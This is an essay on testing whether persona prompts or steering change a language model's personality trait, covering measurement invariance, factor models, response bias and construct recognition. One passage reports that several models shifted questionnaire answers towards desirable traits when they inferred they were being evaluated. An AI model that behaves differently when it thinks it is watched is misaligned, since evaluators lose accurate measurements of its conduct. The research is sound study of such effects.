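The choice between the three diagrams has been important in research on whether education makes people more intelligent. Here the latent trait is general intelligence, or g, a variable that accounts for the positive correlations between mental tests, and each test corresponds to an item. Education might raise g, or it might improve particular skills without changing g.

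Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, analyzed data from 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied cognitive tests at age 70. They used structural equation models to compare a route from education to the later scores through g with direct routes to particular tests. The items-only diagram did best, and they concluded that the association consisted of direct effects on specific skills and didn't run through g.

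The result is good evidence against the trait-only diagram, but weaker evidence that education leaves g unchanged. A trait-only model has to account for ten differences in test scores with one number, γ. A model with γ at zero and a direct effect on every test has ten free numbers, so it fits any ten differences exactly. A model with one anchor test, nine direct effects and a free γ fits them equally well, so fit alone can't show that γ is zero. Someone who draws that conclusion must also prefer the explanation with fewer direct effects, or have outside reasons to think that education doesn't directly affect certain tests. The same judgement favours items 3 to 6 as anchors for manipulation B, and it may well be right, but it doesn't come from the data.

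Nobody assigned the schooling at random, either. Controlling for intelligence at 11 removes an obvious source of confounding, since brighter children tend to stay at school longer. But a love of reading, for example, might still lead to both more schooling and a better vocabulary at 70, which would look like a direct effect of education on vocabulary.

A later meta-analysis, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence*, combined 142 effect sizes from studies with over 600,000 participants and designs better suited to causal questions, such as changes in the school-leaving age. An additional year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, with gains in every broad category of ability. Gains in every category don't show that education raises g, because schools teach many things, and separate improvements in many skills would produce the same pattern. An effect through g also requires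 the gains to be proportional to the tests' loadings on g.

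## Testing measurement invariance between manipulated and control conditions

The MIMIC model assumes that the loadings, the trait's variance and the residual variances are the same with and without the prompt. Multi-group factor analysis doesn't require this assumption, because it fits the one-factor equation in each condition and then tests which of these numbers can be held equal across the two conditions.

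### The four steps

With C for the control condition and M for the manipulated one, the equations for item i are

control: xᵢ = τᵢC + λᵢCη + εᵢ

manipulated: xᵢ = τᵢM + λᵢMη + εᵢ

The residual variances are θᵢC and θᵢM (theta). In the control condition, the researcher sets the trait's mean to 0 and its variance to 1. In the manipulated condition, the mean is γ, the trait effect, and the variance is φ (phi). φ can differ from 1 because the prompt may raise the trait more for some personas than others.

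The researcher fits four models in order, and each one keeps the requirements of the models before it. The degrees of freedom are for six items.

| Step | New requirement | Added degrees of freedom | What a failure says about the manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | One factor fits in each condition | 18 | Some answers now vary together for a reason other than the trait |
| Metric | λᵢM = λᵢC for every item | 5 | Some answers now depend more or less strongly on the trait |
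| Scalar | τᵢM = τᵢC for every item | 5 | Some answers shifted by more or less than the trait effect predicts |
| Strict | θᵢM = θᵢC for every item | 6 | Some answers became more or less variable among personas with the same trait level |

A configural failure counts against the manipulation only if one factor fits the control answers. If one factor doesn't fit them, the scale was unsuitable even without the manipulation.

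When the loadings and intercepts are equal in both conditions, each item's shift is λᵢγ. This is the proportionality rule that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proved. The scalar step has 5 degrees of freedom, the same number as their test T0.

In lavaan, the scalar model for six items is:

```
model <- 'trait =~ x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + x6'
cfa(model, data = answers, group = "condition", std.lv = TRUE,
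    group.equal = c("loadings", "intercepts"))
```

Removing "intercepts" gives the metric model, and adding "residuals" gives the strict one.

This code treats the two conditions as separate groups of respondents, which is wrong if the same personas answer in both. In that case, the researcher should put both sets of answers in one row per persona, so that six items become twelve variables. The model then has one trait for each condition, and the two traits can correlate. The two residuals of each item should also be free to correlate, because a dislike of parties that the trait doesn't explain affects a persona's answer in both conditions. The researcher then fits the same four models, setting the loadings, intercepts and residual variances equal across conditions in turn.

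Most researchers stop at the scalar step. Sterner and colleagues explain that strict invariance is difficult to achieve and that comparing average trait levels doesn't require it. But the strict step matters for testing whether the prompt acts only through the trait. Suppose a prompt makes half of the personas more willing to call themselves the life of the party and the other half less willing by the same amount. The item's mean doesn't change, so the scalar step passes, but the residual variance rises. For the strict step to be meaningful, the researcher has to average the same number of samples per answer in both conditions, because averaging fewer samples also raises the residual variance.

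### Why passing the metric step is not enough

Adding a constant to an item's answers doesn't change its covariances. If manipulation B in the six-item example adds the same 1.9 to items 1 and 2 for every persona, it passes the configural and metric steps perfectly, although the trait never changed. Manipulation C, which raised the trait by 0.6 and added 0.38 to every raw answer, also passes both. Only the scalar step separates B and C from manipulation A, which acted through the trait alone.

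Equal loadings show only that the items relate to one another in the same way in both conditions, so they are not evidence that a manipulation worked through one trait.

*Part 3: Measurement Invariance*, an online tutorial, demonstrates this with a simulated marketing experiment. About half of the 400 consumers see green advertising, which raises their true intention to buy green products by 0.40 standard deviations. The advertising also adds 0.80 to two of the four items that measure this intention. The metric step passes (chi-squared rises by 11.3 on 8 degrees of freedom, p = .19), but the scalar step fails (chi-squared rises by 179.7 on 8 degrees of freedom).

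Keeping all intercepts equal despite the failure of invariance would give an estimated trait effect of 0.865, more than twice the true value of 0.40. Freeing the intercepts of the two affected items lowers the estimate to 0.191, which is less than half the true value, although the tutorial calls it close. With about 200 people in each condition and only two unaffected items, the standard error is roughly 0.11, so an error of this size isn't surprising. Choosing the right anchors removes the bias, but the estimate can still be far from the true value.

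Real studies show the same pattern. *Measure of Emotional Episodes with Music (MEEM)* compared questionnaire answers across different vignettes. All five constructs passed the configural step, three passed the metric step and none passed the scalar step. The paper describes the scalar failure as expected, on the grounds that the vignettes themselves change the intercepts. That prediction is reasonable, but it implies that the vignettes don't act only through the constructs, because a vignette that changed only the level of an emotion would leave every intercept the same.

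Skipping the scalar step can hide serious problems. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* (2010) re-analyses a study of ethnic differences on a Dutch intelligence test for children. The bias seemed small until a test of the intercepts showed it was severe. Many researchers don't test invariance at all. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reviewed 918 comparisons of average trait levels in two journals. The articles mentioned invariance for only 40 of them, and the reviewers couldn't reproduce any of those tests.

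### Chi-squared tests and changes in fit

Researchers usually decide whether a step has failed in one of two ways. They can use a chi-squared difference test to check whether the added equalities worsen the fit by more than chance would. Or they can use the change in a fit index. A step fails if the comparative fit index (CFI), for which 1 is perfect, drops by more than 0.01, or if the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), for which 0 is perfect, rises by more than 0.01. When there are many groups, some methodologists allow changes of 0.02 in CFI and 0.03 in RMSEA at the metric step.

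Like T0, the chi-squared test becomes too strict in large samples. In the six-item example, with a residual variance of 0.5 for each item, a prompt might work through the trait except for an extra 0.05 points on item 1. With 500 separate personas in each condition, the expected chi-squared value for the scalar step is then 5.9, well below the 5% threshold of 11.1. With 10,000 in each condition, the same deviation gives an expected value of about 24, and the test will nearly always reject.

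The CFI rule has the opposite weakness. For the same items, an item-specific effect on item 1 has to reach about 0.22 points before CFI drops by 0.01, well above the tolerance of 0.12 in the earlier design example, and using more personas doesn't lower that threshold. The result also depends heavily on which items are in the scale. Manipulation C would lower CFI by more than 0.1, but by only about 0.014 if the reverse-keyed item were removed.

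The two rules often disagree. Sterner and colleagues compared nearly 6,000 people from two world regions on a moral questionnaire. Requiring equal loadings raised chi-squared by 38.4 on 4 degrees of freedom, which clearly rejects equal loadings, but the RMSEA stayed at 0.06, which clearly passes. They warn against applying the cut-offs blindly, because suitable values depend on sample size and model complexity.

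For a language model experiment, it makes more sense to estimate how much each loading and intercept differs between conditions, relative to the anchor items, and to compare the confidence intervals for these differences with a tolerance set in advance. The tests of the four steps are still a useful summary. If the data are single sampled answers on a five-point scale, the researcher should use a version of the factor model for ordered categories. Expected answers, weighted by the language model's probabilities, are close enough to continuous for the ordinary version, as long as few of them are near the ends of the scale.

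### A questionnaire about a nonsense word

The psychologist John Protzko tried to show in 2022 that measurement invariance can hold when two groups answer questions about different things. He randomly assigned 1,500 people to answer five items about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. Everyone also answered five items about free will. Protzko treated the life and gavagai items as one scale, found that invariance held between the groups, and concluded that invariance doesn't guarantee that a scale measures the same thing in both groups.

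Whether it held depends on the rule. This table shows the fit of the models for all ten items.

| Step | Comparative fit index | Rise in chi-squared | Added degrees of freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | .983 | | |
| Metric | .981 | 29.7 | 8 |
| Scalar | .977 | 57.5 | 8 |
| Strict | .922 | 679.6 | 10 |

The metric and scalar steps pass by the 0.01 rule but fail the chi-squared test. The strict step fails by both criteria, and the standardised loadings suggest why. They range from .91 to .94 for gavagai and from .81 to .93 for the meaning of life, so people's answers about gavagai were more alike from item to item. This makes sense, because someone with only a vague idea of what gavagai is has little reason to answer one question about it differently from the next.

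*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) counts the gavagai result as a severe violation and adds experiments with more informative manipulations. In two of them, participants watched either a video explaining the rules behind figural matrices, a common type of reasoning puzzle, or an irrelevant video. They then took intelligence tests that included such puzzles. The trained group did better on the matrices than its performance on the other tests would predict, and invariance failed severely. Because the treatment is known to have directly affected particular tests, these experiments check whether the method can detect such an effect. In a language model study, a deliberately item-specific prompt provides the same check.

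The reply seems right that Protzko's data don't support a finding of invariance. But a stricter test wouldn't answer his broader worry, because testing invariance only compares the two conditions with each other and can't show what the shared variable is.

For a later paper, *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, researchers put the nonsense word "gavagai" into a questionnaire about mindset and asked people afterwards whether they had given the word a meaning. Only 12.7% said they hadn't. Most respondents apparently had something in mind when they answered, so their answers could reflect a real common variable even though the questionnaire's title doesn't describe it. If a persona prompt passes all four steps on an extraversion scale, we have good evidence that it changed one variable behind the answers, but we need other evidence to call that variable extraversion.

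### Stereotype threat as a model for the design

Stereotype threat is the theory that people do worse on a test when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group's ability. The reminder is supposed to lower their scores without lowering their ability, which is the items-only diagram. Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005), in *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance*, used invariance tests to check for this in three experiments. They worked out beforehand what different kinds of direct effect would do to the model:

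| Direct effect | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| The same for everyone, on one test | That test's intercept |
| Different from person to person, on one test | Its intercept and its residual variance |
| Different from person to person, on two tests together | Both intercepts and residual variances, and the two tests vary together more than the trait explains |
| Larger for people with more ability | The test's loading, usually with its intercept and residual variance |

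All of these apply to a persona prompt if we replace tests with items and ability with the trait.

In the first experiment, 295 Dutch secondary school students, 138 of them from ethnic minorities, took three short tests. A random half, the threat condition, received a booklet that first asked about their ethnic background and called each test an intelligence test. Minority students' average scores on the numerical test didn't differ significantly between the threat condition (4.67) and the control condition (4.88). However, the test's loading on the common factor, intelligence, was 0.04 for minority students in the threat condition and 0.92 in the other groups. The factor accounted for 0.1% of the variance in these students' numerical scores, compared with 30% in the other groups.

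One explanation is that the threat hurt the more able students and slightly helped the others, so the average barely changed. A MIMIC model would not have detected this, because it tests for direct effects on the means and assumes equal loadings. The difference showed up in the metric step of the multi-group model.

The number warrants caution because it comes from 73 students and has a standard error of 0.20. Wicherts and colleagues also chose to free this loading based on the data. With only three tests, they couldn't rule out that the threat had affected the other two.

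The other two experiments look more like manipulations B and C. The second was a re-analysis of three mathematics tests. A model with equal loadings fitted well (chi-squared rose by 2.7 on 4 degrees of freedom), but one with equal intercepts didn't (16.4 on 4). Women under threat had a lower intercept on the difficult test and a higher one on the easy test. Wicherts and colleagues had to leave out the 30 women in the control condition because two of the tests correlated negatively in that group. They compared threatened women with men instead, so sex may account for some of the difference.

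The third experiment had a complete design, with 283 psychology students, four arithmetic tests and three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention sex differences, one denied them, and one stated that women score lower. Equal loadings again fitted well (8.8 on 15 degrees of freedom), but equal intercepts did not (41.3 on 15). The misfit came from a difficult number series test, whose intercept was 5.92 for women who had read that women score lower, 8.40 for men who had read the same text, and 7.19 for everyone else. After Wicherts and colleagues freed those two intercepts, they could keep each sex's average ability equal across the three conditions without a significant loss of fit (3.9 on 4).

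This is what the items-only diagram predicts, but the conclusion depends on using the other three tests as anchors and on earlier steps, in which Wicherts and colleagues had freed three residual variances. They acknowledged this problem and repeated the tests separately in each condition. Invariance between men and women held when the instructions didn't mention sex differences, but intercept invariance clearly failed when the instructions said that women score lower (22.4 on 3).

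A study of persona prompts can use the same sequence to test a different hypothesis. A researcher who thinks that a prompt works through extraversion expects it to change the average trait level but not the intercepts, which is the reverse of what Wicherts and colleagues expected.

### When a strong prompt removes the differences between personas

Suppose the researcher tells every persona to be extremely extraverted, and the model complies. The shy librarian and the outgoing salesman now have almost the same trait level. The covariance of two items is λᵢλⱼ times the trait's variance, so it shrinks towards zero even if the prompt acted only through the trait and every loading stayed the same.

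Suppose two items have loadings of 0.8 and residual variances of 0.36, and a strong prompt reduces the trait's variance from 1 to 0.04.

| | Control | Strong prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loading | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Covariance of the two items | 0.64 | 0.026 |
| Correlation of the two items | .64 | .07 |
| Standardised loading | .80 | .26 |
| Standard error of the covariance with 200 personas | 0.084 | 0.027 |

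When only the spread of the trait has shrunk, a researcher who compares correlations or standardised loadings will wrongly conclude that the items no longer measure the same trait. The same mistake can arise in the configural model, where loadings and intercepts are not constrained to be equal across the two conditions and the software sets the trait's variance to 1 in both. The smaller spread then appears as a reduction in all the loadings by the same factor.

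The metric step handles this correctly in principle, because it keeps the loadings equal and estimates the trait's variance in the manipulated condition. But the covariance under the strong prompt is no larger than its standard error, so the data barely constrain the loadings there. The metric step will probably pass, but it would also pass if some loadings had changed a lot. The CFI is also unreliable here, because it measures how much better a model fits than one with no correlations, and there are hardly any correlations to explain.

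Fu and Green state in a proposition that the covariances between items can determine the loadings only if the trait varies. Their other method, which estimates loadings from the shifts, doesn't help here because it assumes there are no item-specific effects.

A collapse in the trait's variance lowers every covariance between items by the same factor, whereas a real drop in one item's sensitivity to the trait (its loading) lowers only the covariances involving that item. In the Dutch experiment, the numerical test was no longer related to the other two tests, but the model could keep the trait's variance equal across conditions, so a collapse in that variance wouldn't explain the result.

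The best remedy is a weaker manipulation. If the prompt only halves the trait's variance, the correlation in the example is still .47, and the covariance is six times its standard error. Changing the form of the prompt may also help. "You are extremely extraverted" gives every persona the same target, whereas "you are somewhat more outgoing than the description suggests" sets a target relative to where the persona started. Steering might preserve differences between personas better than a strong prompt, since it adds the same vector to different activations, but this is worth checking in the pilot data.

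More varied background personas also help, because a wider spread of the trait in the control condition leaves more variance after the manipulation. The researcher should report the trait's variance in each condition and compare unstandardised loadings. Fu and Green recommend unstandardised scaling in general, because standardising brings in quantities that differ from sample to sample. Here that quantity is the trait's variance, which the prompt changed.

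If answers in the manipulated condition have almost no variance, researchers can still test whether the mean shifts are proportional to the loadings from the control condition, as long as the answers haven't reached the end of the scale. They should then report that the loadings in the manipulated condition are unknown.

### Letting every parameter depend on the dose

Multi-group models need separate conditions, so five strengths of a steering vector would mean five groups, each with its own set of numbers. Moderated nonlinear factor analysis replaces the groups with equations. For a dose d, with d = 0 in the control condition, a simple version is

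loading of item i = λᵢ + aᵢd

intercept of item i = τᵢ + bᵢd

mean of the trait = γd

variance of the trait = exp(ωd)

The exponential function keeps the variance positive and makes it 1 in the control condition. If the manipulation acts only through the trait, every aᵢ and bᵢ is zero, while γ and ω can take any value. A MIMIC model fixes ω and every aᵢ at zero, so Sterner and colleagues describe the moderated model as a flexible extension of it. Residual variances can have their own equation.

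*Causal Parameter Moderation* applies this method to treatments, so a collapse of the trait's variance is one of the effects it estimates. If we set the strength of the strong prompt in the example above to 1, then ω = ln 0.04 = −3.2. The equation predicts a variance of 0.20 at half that strength and 0.45 at a quarter.

When one model includes several doses, the milder doses leave enough variance to show whether the loadings are changing, and the stronger ones add information about the mean. But this works only if the equations have the right form. If a loading stays constant up to a moderate dose and then drops suddenly, a straight line will describe it badly, and the strongest dose contains too little information to reveal the error. It is therefore worth fitting the mild doses alone to check that the results agree.

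Like the MIMIC model, this one needs anchor items. At least one item must have a constant loading and a constant intercept, or the data can't determine γ and ω.

### Looking for the cause of a failure

Sterner and colleagues object to the way researchers often treat measurement invariance as a test they must pass before comparing averages. When invariance fails, they argue, something has caused the items to work differently, and the researcher should find out what. They recommend drawing a causal diagram with the variables that might be responsible and including those variables in the model.

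They illustrate the point with a simulation of 1,000 people from two regions. The loadings grow with age, and people in one region are older on average, but region has no effect of its own on the items. A multi-group analysis by region rejects equal loadings (p = .003), which suggests that people in the two regions understand the questionnaire differently. In a moderated model that includes both age and region, age changes the loadings of four items by about 0.3 per standard deviation, and the effects of region are all close to zero.

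A paired persona experiment rules out this explanation. The same personas answer in both conditions, so the distribution of their described ages, jobs and hobbies is the same. If invariance fails, the prompt must have changed something besides the trait. *Don't let MI be misunderstood*, a preprint on the same causal approach, points out that an intervention may well be expected to do this, and that the change may be interesting in its own right.

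Finding the cause is easier with a language model than with people, because the researcher can rewrite the prompt or the items and run the experiment again. Suppose a prompt to answer as a librarian raises the intercept of "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". The model may be comparing the persona with other librarians, so the researcher can add "compared with people in general" to every item in both conditions. If the intercepts then agree, the comparison group is a good explanation. If the difference remains, the researcher can try other changes, such as removing the library's public events from the prompt. The researcher should then test the explanation on new personas.

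## Ruling out response styles and recognition of what an item measures

Passing the tests in the previous sections is evidence that a single variable produces the item shifts, but it doesn't identify that variable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's proof of proportionality also applies to any other variable with the same loadings.

Suppose four extraversion items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6, and raters score their social desirability as 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −1.5, where 0 is neutral. An instruction to make a good impression shifts each answer by 0.4 times its item's desirability score. The shifts are then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6, the same as a one-unit rise in extraversion would produce, even though the one variable that changed was the tendency to choose desirable answers.

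That tendency is a response style, a way of answering that doesn't depend on the trait the item measures. A language model might also recognise the construct (the psychological attribute) that an item is meant to measure and choose the answer that fits its prompt. Either behaviour can produce a pass, and the two need different controls.

### What the reverse-keyed item adds in manipulation C

Manipulation C in the six-item example combined a trait effect of 0.6 with 0.38 points of extra agreement on every raw answer. The table compares the results with and without the reverse-keyed item.

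| | Five forward-keyed items | All six items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratios of shift to loading | 1.08 to 1.55 | −0.03 to 1.55 |
| Share of squared shifts that the loadings account for | 99% | 84% |
| Estimated trait effect, line through the origin | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Estimated trait effect, line with a constant | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard error of that last estimate if each shift has an error of 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

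The shifts on the five forward-keyed items look roughly proportional to the items' loadings. Only item 5, which has the lowest loading, lies more than 0.12 points from the best line through the origin. But the slope of that line is almost twice the true trait effect. The problem shows only in the reverse-keyed item, where the two effects nearly cancel.

The remedy is to let the line cross the vertical axis anywhere:

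shiftᵢ = γλᵢ + c

Here γ is the trait effect, and c is the change in agreement, which is the same for every raw answer. All six shifts lie exactly on the line with γ = 0.6 and c = 0.38. Fitting this line works where the robust estimator failed because it doesn't require any item to be unaffected by the added agreement.

If the data had no error, the five forward-keyed items alone would give the same two numbers. But their loadings only range from 0.4 to 0.8, so a small error in the shifts changes the slope of the line a lot. Including one reverse-keyed item makes the estimate about three and a half times as precise.

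Adding a constant to the regression doesn't replace the check on single items. For manipulation B, which raised items 1 and 2 by 1.9 points and didn't change the trait, the same regression gives γ = 1.0 and c = 0.2. Both numbers are meaningless because the line fits badly, with items 1 and 2 lying 0.9 points above it and items 3 and 4 lying 0.8 points below.

### How much of a model's answers is response style

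Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a formal model much like the one for manipulation C. A respondent has a trait level θ (theta) and a response bias b, and the answer scale has a midpoint m, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The expected raw answers are

forward-keyed items: θ + b

reverse-keyed items: 2m − θ + b

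A respondent with θ = 4 and no response bias (b = 0) answers 4 to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed ones. A respondent with θ = 3 and b = 1 answers 4 to both. If b and θ are uncorrelated, the covariance across respondents between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages is Var(b) − Var(θ). The two averages therefore correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively when they differ mainly in response bias.

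Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For all five traits, the correlation between forward- and reverse-keyed averages was negative among people (−.69 to −.82) and positive among models (+.61 to +.81). For extraversion, it was −.75 among people and +.81 among models. Under the formal model, the share of the differences that comes from response bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is this correlation, which gives 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

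Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations remained between +.55 and +.74 when those models were excluded. Negation is another possible explanation, because reverse-keyed items often contain it, as in "Don't talk a lot", and language models handle it unreliably. Leaving out the negated reverse-keyed items changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so negation isn't the cause.

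Meyer and colleagues also examined 29 scales and tasks with different shares of reverse-keyed items. In the models, items correlated less with one another after reverse scoring as this share increased (r = −.95, compared with −.41 in people). The average inter-item correlation was 0.61 for scales with few or no reverse-keyed items and near zero for balanced scales. High internal consistency on a scale without reverse-keyed items is therefore no evidence of a trait in a language model. They conclude that the psychological profiles reported for models are largely products of the questionnaires.

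That conclusion concerns differences between models that answer as themselves. The share of variance due to response bias can be high because the bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. If post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant) has given most models a similar default character, even a modest bias would account for most of the differences in their answers. Background personas make the trait vary much more. The study tested neither personas nor steering, so its percentages can't be applied to them directly.

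Agreement also can't explain the largest persona effects. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait in this questionnaire are reverse-keyed, so a model that agreed with everything would score near the middle of the scale, far below the 4.90 that GPT-4o reached with Serapio-García and colleagues' strongest extraversion prompt. Agreement is a more plausible explanation for the effects of moderate manipulations, which may be no larger than the effect of a change in response style.

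The formal model also gives a quick check of a manipulation that doesn't require loadings. Half the sum of the average forward-keyed and reverse-keyed shifts estimates the change in bias, and half their difference estimates the change due to the trait. For manipulation C, the average shifts are 0.76 and 0.02. Half the sum is 0.39, close to the 0.38 that was added. Half the difference is 0.37, which is what a trait effect of 0.6 produces when the average loading is 0.62.

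### Styles other than agreement

The constant can also be negative. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several wordings. On the English tasks, GPT-4o accepted the proposed statement 2,129 times when choosing between two neutral options, but only 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed.

The counts fit a tendency to reject statements better than they fit Braun's conclusion that the models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it means. When GPT-4o was asked whether it *disagreed*, a "no" meant accepting the statement, and it gave this answer only 1,476 times. All five models rejected the statement more often under both wordings than under the neutral one. This looks like the reverse of human yea-saying, at least for those models and legal questions. Braun found no consistent pattern in German and Polish.

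Models may also use the answer scale differently from people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer 68 items about work while simulating real Lithuanian employees, and compared the results with the employees' own answers. A simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 across items, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. Neither an instruction to avoid response biases nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap between models and people, so telling a model to answer without bias is not an adequate control.

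A manipulation might change this spread. If it makes every answer 1.5 times as far from the midpoint of 3, an item with a control mean of 3.8 rises to 4.2, and one with a control mean of 2.2 falls to 1.8. These shifts depend on the control means, not the loadings. Choosing items with control means near 3 removes most of the problem, and the residual variances will still show that the spread has changed.

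### Why desirability is harder to detect

Reverse-keyed items don't distinguish a trait from a tendency to choose desirable answers. Making friends easily is desirable and having little to say is undesirable, so this tendency raises agreement with a forward-keyed extraversion item and lowers agreement with a reverse-keyed one, just as extraversion would. Meyer and colleagues point out that desirability therefore counts as trait variance in their analysis. Even the 10–19% of differences between models that they attribute to traits may partly reflect this tendency.

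Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a manipulation aimed only at desirability. Nine models answered 60 Big Five statements as each of 50 personas, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. The second instruction significantly raised scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness and lowered them for neuroticism in every model. So an instruction that doesn't target extraversion can reliably raise extraversion scores.

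The study doesn't show whether this instruction would pass a proportionality test. The researchers estimated trait levels with a model that gives each statement the same parameters under both instructions, so they assumed what the test would have to check. Their data would be well suited to such a test.

As a remedy, Okada and colleagues paired statements from different traits that were almost equally desirable. The language model had to indicate which statement described the persona better, and by how much. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait still shifted significantly. However, the estimated profiles matched the personas' intended profiles less closely, although most correlations stayed at .50 or above. The weaker match may be partly due to having 30 answers per persona instead of 60.

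*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* describes earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 shifted their answers further towards desirable traits when they inferred that they were being evaluated. A manipulation that makes a prompt look more like a test could therefore change the answers even if it doesn't mention any trait.

Desirability is also related to the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across questionnaires. Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 correlated with it at more than .50 in absolute value. To find out what the component reflects, three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties without seeing any model's answers. When all six ratings were used together to predict each item's correlation with the component, the standardised coefficients were .23 for inner life and −.41 for desirability,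 and the other four properties had no clear effect.

All six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items in how they related to the component. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each questionnaire's items by how the models' answers varied together instead of using the published scoring keys, so the component's 47.1% share of the variance describes shared patterns in the answers, not a correlation between conventional trait scores.

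The result still matters for the choice of control prompt. Most persona prompts tell the model to answer as a human being. If the control prompt doesn't, the difference between conditions may reflect both the intended trait and a greater tendency to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations. Giving both conditions a background persona avoids this.

### Recognising the construct

Language models can recognize what common questionnaires measure. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models matched items to the right trait or value with an average accuracy score (F1) of .94, where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits gives .2. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer an item so as to obtain a given score, it missed by 0.10 points on average, while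 random answers would miss by roughly 2 points. Most of the stronger models also correctly identified which answers to reverse.

This experiment shows an ability the models have when asked to use it. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, looked for signs that recognition shapes ordinary answers. They rewrote all 84 items of a Big Five questionnaire and a values questionnaire to make the construct less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going "long after others have run out of things to say".

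They then measured how much of the variation in a model's item scores the construct labels explained. This share is high if a model gives similar scores to all items for the same trait and different scores to items for other traits.

| | Original items | Rewritten items | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Five questionnaire | 49% | 24% | 9% |
| Values questionnaire | 53% | 43% | 23% |

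The share fell in all eight models for the Big Five (p = .004) and in five of the eight for values, which could be chance (p = .078). Recognition therefore probably contributes to the consistency of Big Five answers. But the rewriting also made items narrower, and answers to narrower items usually depend more on things other than the trait. A talkative person, for example, may not outlast everyone else in a conversation. People might also answer the rewritten items less consistently, so giving people both versions would show how much of the models' drop is due to the loss of cues.

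Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seems to strengthen the role of these cues. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. The share that the labels explained rose from 42% to 61% on average for the original values items, but stayed at 45% for the rewritten items. The increase was smaller for the rewritten items in all four models, but four models provide only weak evidence (p = .0625), and the Big Five questionnaire didn't show this pattern consistently.

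They also looked for the same structure outside questionnaires. They took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. Human raters had already linked the replies to values and traits. The value labels explained about 4% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, which is what random labels would explain. Models also recognised the constructs in these replies poorly, with an average F1 of .09.

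The contrast between 53% and 4% exaggerates the difference between questionnaires and behaviour. When people rated how similar the same replies were to their own thinking, their ratings followed the value labels only weakly: the labels explained 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% for random labels. A reply's log-probability also depends on its length and wording, which could hide a weak influence of values.

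### When recognition is itself one variable

Recognition might not be an alternative to a single latent variable at all. Suppose the model represents how strongly each statement indicates extraversion, sᵢ, and the prompt sets a target level of extraversion, t. The answer to item i could then be

xᵢ = τᵢ + sᵢt + εᵢ

This is the one-factor equation, with sᵢ as the loading and t as the latent trait. If a persona prompt changes only t, it acts on the answers through one internal variable, so it should pass the tests. Recognition isn't an error if the only question is whether the answers share such a variable.

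The claim that the prompt made the model more extraverted in general depends on whether the variable t affects only answers to recognisable personality items or also affects how the model writes to a user. These two readings lead to different predictions, but proportionality can't always distinguish them.

Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8, and a prompt that raises t by one unit shifts it by 0.8. Rewriting the item to reduce cues to the construct halves how strongly the model recognises it, so the shift falls to 0.4. Background personas also work through t, so the loading falls to 0.4 too, and the ratio of shift to loading remains 1. A researcher who checks only this ratio would wrongly conclude that recognition plays no role.

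The drop in the loading is more informative, especially when compared with human data. If rewording the item hardly changes the loading for people but halves it for the model, the model's answers depend on cues that people don't need. If both loadings fall by the same proportion, the reworded item is a worse measure of the trait.

False labels would provide a more direct test. The researcher could print "This item measures orderliness" above a statement about parties, in both conditions. If the extraversion prompt then shifts the answer much less, the effect depends on how the model classifies the item. If the shift stays the same, the statement's content is probably enough to produce it. The model may recognize that the label is wrong and ignore it, so the researcher could also ask it, in separate calls, which construct the labelled item measures.

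The most useful evidence comes from behaviour that doesn't resemble a questionnaire. The researcher could take the replies that Song and colleagues used and compare the log-probability of each one with and without the manipulation. The reply's length and most of its other features are the same in both conditions, so much of their influence cancels. If t also governs ordinary conversation, replies that human raters associate with extraversion should become more probable relative to other replies to the same request.

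Another option is to compare questionnaire answers with free responses. Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests that invited a behaviour without requiring it, and had people rate 25 models' responses. The models' self-reports didn't match their behaviour well. A persona experiment could use requests like these in both conditions. If the questionnaire answers clearly shifted but the free responses didn't, that would suggest a variable largely confined to questionnaires, provided the free-response measure was sensitive enough to detect a change.

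### Controls

Before testing any of these explanations, a researcher should check that the answers depend on the items. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted the validity scales of clinical questionnaires to 20 models' reports of confidence in their own answers. Cacioli judged the reports of four models uninterpretable. One of the adapted indices, the share of the most common answer, also works for personality items. If it is close to 100% on the raw answers in either condition, the shifts aren't evidence about a trait.

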